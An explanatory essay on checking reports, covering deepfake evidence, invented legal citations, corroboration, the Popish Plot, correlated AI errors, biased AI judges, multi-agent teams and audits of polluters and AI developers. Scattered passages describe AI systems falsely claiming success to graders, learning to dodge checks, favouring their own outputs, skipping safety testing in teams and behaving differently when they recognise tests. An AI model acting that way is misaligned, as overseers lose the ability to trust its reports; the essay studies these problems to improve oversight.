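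Canadian legislation is less demanding. It presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. The litigator Kelly Friedman, quoted in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), argues that many deepfakes would pass that test. Ontario is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province expected to have the text in November.

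### The liar's dividend

According to National Magazine, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage of being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

The clearest evidence comes from politics. In 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation regained some support if the report was in text, but generally not if it was on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, and participants in Wang's study often rejected genuine video, so this tactic may start to work against video too.

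Lawyers have tried the tactic. According to Mitchell, the judge at one trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 let a defence lawyer ask an FBI agent whether AI had manipulated a video, though the lawyer could offer no support for the idea. Most of the few Canadian deepfake cases also involve a defendant who disputes apparently genuine evidence. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. There is good evidence that people try this tactic in court but much less that it works, and nobody can see how often such a suggestion sways a jury.

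The claim that a recording is fake is testimony. If everyone damaged by a recording would call it fake, the claim is equally common whether or not the recording is genuine, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence either way. Courts are therefore right to require evidence beyond the claim. Furman's committee notes that judges can already stop lawyers from arguing that nothing on a screen deserves belief. A federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case.

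### Citations that AI invented

False legal citations have become more common since 2023, even though a court can check one in minutes and they should be easy to deter. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database had recorded more than 500 such cases worldwide, and Mach reports that Canada alone had seen hundreds by October 2026.

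One reason is that the deterrence condition assumes a speaker who knows that the report is false. Most of these lawyers did not know. They had failed to check, so the penalty has to make checking worthwhile:

penalty > cost of checking ÷ (chance of an invented citation × chance that someone catches it)

Suppose an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case.

| Cost of checking | Chance that someone catches it | Fine needed |
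|---|---|---|
| $600 (two hours' work) | 50% | $24,000 |
| $600 | 100% | $12,000 |
| $20 (mostly software) | 50% | $800 |

A lawyer also risks embarrassment and perhaps a career, so the fine can be smaller. Even so, making the check easier does far more than doubling the rate of detection. Some Canadian bodies now also require a personal guarantee. According to Law360 Canada, the Ontario Land Tribunal requires anyone who files a document to declare whether AI was used and confirm that they have verified every authority.

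Facts are harder to check than court decisions, because there is "no CanLII for facts", as Slaw puts it, referring to Canada's free database of court decisions. Courts have punished some fabricated evidence severely. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge dismissed the whole case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated videos. The judge noticed partly because the people in the videos had stiff faces and flat voices, but newer models make fewer such mistakes.

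### Who can be penalised for an AI system's false report

An AI system has no money or liberty to lose, but its developer can penalise false reports during training. The deterrence condition helps show how large the penalty must be. If a grader catches 5% of false claims of success, and an undetected one earns the same reward as real success, the penalty for a caught claim has to be about 20 times that reward before admitting failure scores better on average. A large penalty may also teach the model to avoid the grader's checks instead of telling the truth, so the rate of detection matters as much as it does in court.

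Courts can punish a person who adopts a system's report as their own, as they punish lawyers for invented citations. But a witness commits perjury only if they do not believe what they swear, so someone who signs an agent's report in good faith has not committed it. The less they check the report, the easier it is to plead good faith. The penalty should therefore be for failing to check, and only where the person could have checked. If someone has to approve 200 reports a day, it is better to penalise the organisation that set that number.

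Organisations have tried to avoid liability for what their AI systems say. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. That was fair compensation for one customer, but if only one in 20 harmed customers complains, an airline that pays each complainant what they lost bears only 5% of the harm. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that damages in such cases should equal the loss divided by the chance of being held liable, which here would be 20 times the loss.

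Developers are harder to hold liable. The commentator Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over damaging statements its AI had produced. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) observes that no human had written the words. The parties settled, so the court never decided who the speaker was. There is a good argument for making developers pay part of the cost of false reports, because they can measure how often a model gives them across all its users and reduce the rate for everyone at once, while no single user can do either. But a user may have removed a safeguard or ignored a clear warning, and a developer that paid for every error might train its models to give vague reports that nobody could prove false.

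Penalties therefore suit claims that someone can easily check afterwards. If an agent says it ran a test and an independent log shows it did not, detection may be close to certain, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. But if the agent says a design is safe, a flaw may take ten years to appear, and the company may no longer exist by then.

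## Independent corroboration

An overseer who cannot check a report can ask someone else about the same event. Boyle wanted several people to watch his air-pump for this reason, and hadith critics looked for a second chain of transmitters. Corroboration is support from a source that did not depend on the first. With it, a few mediocre witnesses can provide strong evidence, but witnesses who share a mistake or a lie add very little, however many there are.

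### Why agreement is strong evidence

Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship has sunk, and three unreliable sailors each report that it did. Each report has a likelihood ratio of only 3, but if the sailors are independent, the ratios multiply to give a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The hearer's odds rise from 0.25 to 6.75, or an 87% chance that the ship has sunk. One report alone would have raised the chance to 43%.

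The sailors' reports are independent if, once the hearer knows whether the ship sank, one sailor's report gives no further clue to what the other sailors will report. If the second and third sailors just repeat what the first told them, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Their reports then have a ratio of 1, and the hearer's estimate should stay at 43%.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a related result in 1785, now known as his jury theorem. He considered a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as it grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. If each member is right only 40% of the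 time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The gain from adding members can also disappear when their errors are not independent. If all 101 members copy their answer from the same newspaper, they are right exactly as often as the newspaper.

Most real sources are partly independent. The table compares two pairs of sources answering yes-or-no questions. Every source is wrong 20% of the time, but in the second pair, one source is also wrong on 60% of the questions that the other gets wrong.

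| | Independent pair | Pair with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 94% | 86% |

A single source gives 80% confidence, so shared errors remove most of the benefit of asking a second one. A pair with shared errors also agrees more often than an independent pair, on 84% of questions instead of 68%, so its agreement looks more reassuring even though it is weaker evidence.

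A less accurate source can be the better check if its errors are independent of the first source's. If the first source is wrong on 20% of questions and the second, independently, on 30%, both are wrong on only 6%, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. But they disagree on 38% of questions, and someone has to settle those.

### The Popish Plot

English law first required two witnesses for treason in 1547. The *Sedition Act 1661* required "two lawfull and credible Witnesses" who would repeat their accusations on oath, face to face with the accused. Seventeen years later, a clergyman named Titus Oates claimed that Jesuits were plotting to kill Charles II and restore Catholic rule. He had made the plot up, but the panic that followed led to the deaths of at least 22 men.

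Many people took two events as confirmation of Titus Oates's claim that Catholics were plotting to kill the king. Someone murdered the magistrate who had taken Oates's sworn statement, and investigators found letters in which Edward Coleman, a Catholic courtier, had sought French help to change English policy. Neither event showed that anyone meant to kill the king.

Oates told his story to Parliament in October 1678, so later informers knew what to say. The law required two witnesses, and William Bedloe became the second. But at a trial that December, Bedloe said that he knew Thomas Whitebread, the head of the English Jesuits, only by sight. That left Oates as the only witness against Whitebread, who should therefore have been acquitted. Instead the Chief Justice discharged the jury and sent Whitebread back to prison. Six months later Bedloe gave much more damaging evidence, saying that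 he had held it back to trap a lawyer who was trying to bribe him. The court accepted this, since only a conviction for perjury disqualified a witness, and Whitebread was hanged.

The prosecution had satisfied the rule, but the second witness added very little evidence of guilt. Suppose, during a panic, a second accuser comes forward against 90% of the guilty men a first informer has named and 70% of the innocent ones. The second accusation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

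Another weakness of the rule was that the two witnesses could describe different acts. In 1680 one informer, Stephen Dugdale, swore that Lord Stafford had offered him £500 in Staffordshire to kill the king. Another swore that Stafford had proposed the same thing to him in Paris five years earlier. The judges held unanimously that two witnesses to two acts were enough, and Stafford was beheaded. Because the informers described different meetings, there was almost nothing on which their accounts could contradict each other.

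Coaching also damaged the defence. Sixteen witnesses swore that Oates had been at the Jesuit college of St Omer, across the Channel, when he claimed to have attended the plotters' main meeting in London. They were almost certainly right about that, but under questioning they contradicted one another on other dates, and one had already admitted to investigators that his superior had told him what to swear. The jury convicted despite their testimony.

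The accusations began to fail in July 1679, at the trial of the queen's physician, Sir George Wakeman. Oates swore that he had seen a treasonable letter from Wakeman and a receipt for £5,000, part of his fee for poisoning the king. A clerk to the Privy Council then testified that the Lord Chancellor had asked Oates the previous September whether he personally knew anything against Wakeman, and that Oates had raised his hands and said he did not. The clerk spoke from his own memory and had no part in the informers' story. The jury acquitted Wakeman, who was the first defendant to be acquitted.

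In 1685 courts convicted Oates of perjury twice. One trial concerned William Ireland, a Jesuit who had been hanged partly on Oates's word. At that trial, 45 witnesses accounted for Ireland's movements on all but one day of a six-week period when Oates had placed him in London. By then the Catholic James II was king, so these witnesses had much less to fear than those who had testified in 1679.

### What the Act of 1696 changed

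The Treason Trials Act (*An Act for regulateing of Tryals in Cases of Treason*, Statutes of the Realm) allowed the accused up to two lawyers and a copy of the charges five days before trial. Defence witnesses could now testify on oath, and the court could compel them to attend. These powers might have saved Ireland, who had managed to call only a handful of witnesses at his trial.

The Act did less about the witnesses themselves. Prosecutors did not have to name them in advance. The two witnesses could still describe different acts, as long as both were part of the same treason. The Act also excluded impeachments, in which Parliament conducts the trial, so it would not have helped Stafford. The US Constitution later required two witnesses to the same act.

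Requiring corroboration also lets some guilty people escape. Sir John Fenwick plotted against William III, but his friends got one of the two witnesses out of the country, so Parliament passed a special act to condemn him without the second witness. He was beheaded in 1697.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models can give the same false answer without conspiring, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against an expected 13%.

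This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the table above, and the two effects compound. If two models are both wrong on the same 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer for about 7% of all questions. Independent models that guessed at random when wrong would do so for about 1.3%.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern with another measure. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Even so, the best models from two different companies, the obvious choice for a second opinion, tend to make similar mistakes.

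Majority voting is less accurate when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models had been independent and each right just 75% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, according to Condorcet's theorem. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

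Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. For equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation r, averaging n forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

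n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models could never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The comparison is rough, because the people and the models answered different questions and every forecaster tends to miss a real surprise. These models are several generations old, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent, because better models have been found to make more similar mistakes.

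### Whether AI judges favour their own kind

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks them down for correct answers that it would have gotten wrong.

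A judge may also favour its own answers. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, those answers may really be better. To get around this, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same answers. It used four families of older open-weight models, and no judge rated its own writing. Each judge still favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answers from the Qwen family, for example, won 62% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54% with the others. The average advantage, 6.7 points, was bigger than most gaps between neighbouring models at the top of a popular leaderboard.

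Familiarity may explain most of the preference. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in its test of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

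A larger panel of judges reduces only the biases that its members do not share. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose whichever answer came first 78% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Showing every pair in both orders and combining the results largely removes this bias, whereas adding more judges who share it would not.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

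Several agents working on the same project may not provide independent corroboration. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with the values their developers intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

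In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five, at 3 points. A small gap on one task was thus a poor guide to the gap on the other.

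Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Some decided that another agent should deal with it. Averaged over the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and they used a Claude model to identify them in the transcripts of other Claude models.

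Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with a safety lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points there but made almost no difference on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

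Nine agents who each approve their own part do not corroborate that the whole program works. For that, at least one of them has to run it. A safety lead makes it more likely that someone will, but a lead that uses the same model as the rest of the team may still miss the same errors.

### What would make a second opinion independent

The biblical story of Susanna contains an early test for collusion. Two elders accuse her of adultery in a garden, and Daniel asks them separately which tree they saw her under. They name different trees, which exposes the lie. Separate questioning works on human liars because each has to invent any details they didn't agree on beforehand. It works less well on two copies of one model, which may invent the same details without communicating.

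Keeping AI agents apart is still worthwhile, because an agent that reads another's conclusion may adopt it. But a useful second opinion also needs different evidence, and preferably a model trained on different data. Suppose an agent reports that a shop's new payment page works:

| Second check | What it shares with the first agent | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent reads the report | Training and evidence | Almost any error in the report |
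| Another company's model reads the report | Evidence and much of the training | A false claim that sounds plausible |
| Another company's model reads an independent log | Much of the training | Anything the log did not record |
| That model makes its own test purchase, without seeing the report | Much of the training | Cases that neither model thought to test |
| A person buys something and checks the bank account | Very little | Faults that one purchase does not reveal |

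Different training data is the hardest of these to arrange, because the leading developers all draw on the public internet and rarely publish exactly what they used. An overseer can instead measure the dependence by giving both models a few hundred tasks with known answers and counting how often the second fails on tasks the first got wrong. The tasks need to resemble the real work, since two models may make different mistakes in law but the same ones in programming.

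A person who sees only the agent's summary also provides little independent corroboration. Like the clerk at Wakeman's trial, they need their own access to the facts, for example by checking the bank account, the patient or the machine.

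## Audit: inspecting a sample

In an audit, someone other than the author of a set of reports inspects a sample of them and uses it to judge the rest. A person can check that a payment page works by buying something and looking at the bank account, but nobody can do that for 10,000 reports a day. An overseer can have someone check a few hundred of them instead. Auditing differs from corroboration, which brings a second source to one particular event, and from full checking, which covers every report.

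An audit removes few false reports directly. If 100 of 10,000 reports are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random will remove about three of them. The main benefits are indirect. The audit gives the reader an estimate of how often the remaining reports are false. It also helps deter lying, because the people who write the reports don't know which ones the auditor will check, so any lie might be exposed.

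### What a random sample can find

If a fraction f of all reports is false, and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False reports | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a sample of 300 reports can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the reports are false. A sample of that size is about as informative for ten million reports as for ten thousand. But the 1% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every false report he examines. If 1% of reports are false and he misses half of the false ones he examines, his chance of finding at least one in the sample drops from 95% to 78%.

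Random samples are poor at finding rare, serious falsehoods. Suppose a company's AI agents write a million reports a month, and ten of these hide a dangerous failure. A random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Now suppose 5,000 of the reports concern large payments or changes to safety systems, and eight of the ten dangerous ones are among them. If the auditor takes the 1,000 from this group, the chance of catching at least one rises to 83%. But anyone who learns how the auditor picks reports can keep a lie out of the group, so it is sensible to pick some of the sample at random from the other reports.

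The auditor also needs a complete list to draw from. If a company leaves its worst reports off the list, no sample, however large, will include them. Registers and numbered logs help because a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

### Hallmarks and company accounts

An English statute of 1300 required silverware to be as pure as the coinage, which was 92.5% silver. It also required the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to test each piece and stamp it with a leopard's head. From 1478 London makers took their work to Goldsmiths' Hall, hence the word "hallmark". An assayer there scraped a little metal from each piece, weighed it, wrapped it in lead and heated it in a small cup of bone ash. The lead and any copper soaked into the cup and left a bead of silver. The piece passed if ten grains of scrapings left a bead of at least nine and a quarter grains; otherwise, the assayer broke it.

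The assayers tested every piece, but only a sample of its metal. A letter stamped beside the leopard's head identified the year, and so the assayer responsible. Buyers could have the metal tested again at any time, which gave the assayer a reason to be careful. He worked for a guild of goldsmiths, so he was not really an outsider, but a London maker could not take his silver to a more lenient assayer elsewhere in the city.

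Forgers got around the test by reusing genuine marks. After Parliament taxed hallmarked silver in 1720, some makers had a small piece tested, then cut out its mark and soldered it into a much heavier piece that the assayer had not examined.

Outside audits of company accounts became common in the 19th century, when investors began to entrust money to directors they had never met. Parliament required companies to appoint auditors in 1844 but dropped the requirement in 1856. In 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed after its directors falsified the balance sheet. Parliament restored the requirement for companies in general in 1900. A modern auditor compares a sample of entries in the books with invoices, asks the bank directly how much money the company has there, writes to some of the company's customers to confirm what they owe, and watches the staff count the stock.

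American auditors adopted the last two checks as standard after a 1938 scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The company's president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented warehouses full of drugs and customers who had bought them. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. The auditors had examined the paperwork thoroughly, as was usual then, but had not visited the warehouses, so they had compared some of the swindler's documents with others he had written.

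### Theodore Porter on rules and distrust

Auditors need a standard to check against, and often this is a number. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argues that officials turn to fixed quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their personal judgement. His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs, and at first the Corps had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. As railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its figures, it wrote increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers, who had much higher standing, also did calculations but kept more discretion over how to use them.

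One objection is that people also count when nobody distrusts them. A shopkeeper who owns the whole business still counts her stock to know what she has. Distrust better explains why officials give up their discretion than why they use numbers.

Porter's thesis is also mainly about why numbers persuade people. A fixed rule makes it harder for an official to favour a friend, but it does not make the figures true, and a dishonest person can work out from the rule exactly what figure to report.

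### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat often did write down that figure. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought that government inspections had failed, ordered the more polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, and the average fee of 24,000 rupees (about $480) was well below the cost of taking the measurements.

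Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to the new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
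- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which could never audit these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees a plant, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

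The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges secretly repeated readings at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it, while the back-checks put only 19% there.

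The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows assume that auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of auditors' passes over back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
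| Share of readings over the limit that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. A pass had been nearly worthless as evidence and became fairly good evidence. Auditors' readings for smoke particles still fell just under the limit more often than the back-checks did, which shows that some auditors kept cheating.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants. More honest auditing might not have reduced pollution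 if the regulator had ignored the reports.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution where it was under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. Better pay cannot be the whole explanation either. Taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the average fee rose by only 21,000, and an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

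The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could have bribed the auditor it was assigned. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business. Under both systems, about 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, so the regulator had to rely on its own inspections of those plants.

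### When the client chooses the auditor

Most company auditors still work under something like Gujarat's old system. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to challenge its accounts. Andersen approved accounts that overstated Enron's profits by more than $500 million over several years, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. One collapse cannot show how often such audits fail, and Andersen had honest clients too.

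Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of this. The researchers had found no reform anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

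Credit ratings have a similar problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. This finding fits what happened in Gujarat, though the study was not a randomised experiment.

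### Outside auditors for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), promising to have outsiders examine their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

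The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No published deadline covers releasing the findings either. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

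The weak point, by Gujarat's standard, is that each company picks its own auditor. The board committee may help, since its members do not run the business, but they answer to shareholders, not to the people a dangerous model might harm. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that audits must be mandatory as well as independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

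Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but they depend heavily on what the developer lets them see. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR had to take those answers on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before METR published it. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, which publishes some of its findings. These arrangements avoid the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, but a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can still offer less access next time.

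Several bills in Congress would make access a legal duty. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year and give it all the unredacted records and staff access it reasonably needed. The developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The lead auditor would have to sign the report, and the developer would have to publish it within 30 days, minus trade secrets and security details, and justify what it had removed. Trahan has since revised the bill.

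That audit would cover only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by writing an undemanding one. The largest developers would therefore also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, and Congress would get a yearly report on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

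Under the July text, developers would choose and pay their auditors but could not make the payment depend on the results. This would rule out the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, which is how lenient auditors won work in Gujarat. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes the "competitive marketplace" of verifiers it would create. Competition could attract skilled people to a field that needs them, but in Gujarat auditors competed on price and leniency, and the price fell below the cost of doing the work.

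*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. The MONITOR Act would also rely on independent verifiers, but would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so no evaluator would need to please a client. Government inspectors can also fail, which is why Gujarat had turned to private auditors.

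The Gujarat design could be adapted without waiting for government inspectors. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign auditors paid from that fund, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests. The biggest obstacle is that few organisations have the skills, and several of those already work with the developers they would audit. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of a model. Two laboratories testing the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. Paying them to agree would discourage an evaluator from reporting something new.

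Auditors would do better to start with narrower questions that have definite answers. For example, an auditor could draw 300 agent reports at random from a log that the developer cannot edit, rerun the tests the agents claimed to have passed, and publish how many failed. The second team could then recheck 60 of those reports. To find out whether a developer's monitoring works, an auditor could secretly plant violations and count how many the monitor flags. In 2012, the economist David Rahman proposed a similar check on human inspectors, in which the employer alters something at random to see whether the inspector reports it.

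Audits are also more informative when they come as a surprise. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced. If an AI system can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave at other times.

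## Claims that can be checked without trusting the source

An audit saves readers from checking every report, but they then have to trust the auditor. Some claims need no auditor. If someone says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers in a minute, though finding them may have taken much longer. A claim is self-checking if people can test it with less work than its author needed to find it, whoever the author was. A wrong pair of factors never passes the test, so the likelihood ratio of a pass has no upper limit. Anyone may also test a claim by repeating an experiment, but that often takes as much work as the original.

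### Tartaglia's contest with Fior

In the early 16th century Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, discovered how to solve equations of the type x³ + px = q. He did not publish the method. According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, a university teacher's salary and reappointment depended on public contests in which rivals set each other problems, so a secret method gave its owner a valuable advantage. On his deathbed del Ferro taught it to a pupil, Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of arithmetic in Venice, to a contest.

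Each man wrote thirty problems, sealed them and left them with a notary, and each had forty or fifty days to solve the other's. The loser's reputation would suffer and, according to History News Network, he would owe a lavish dinner for every problem he failed to solve. The notary did not need to know algebra, because he only had to keep the papers safe.

All thirty of Fior's problems were of the type he knew how to solve. By Katscher's account, Tartaglia found a general rule on 12 February, eight days before the solutions were due, and then solved all thirty within two hours. Fior got stuck on Tartaglia's more varied questions.

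Applying the rule to x³ + 6x = 20, an example that the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano later printed, means finding two numbers that differ by 20 and whose product is the cube of a third of 6, which is 8. They are √108 + 10 and √108 − 10, or about 20.39 and 0.39. The answer is the difference between their cube roots (about 2.73 and 0.73), which is 2. Checking it takes one line: 2³ + 6 × 2 = 8 + 12 = 20.

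Checking an answer does not require knowing the rule, so Tartaglia could show that he had a method and still keep it secret. Each correct answer showed only that he had solved that one problem, but thirty in a row are hard to explain without a general rule.

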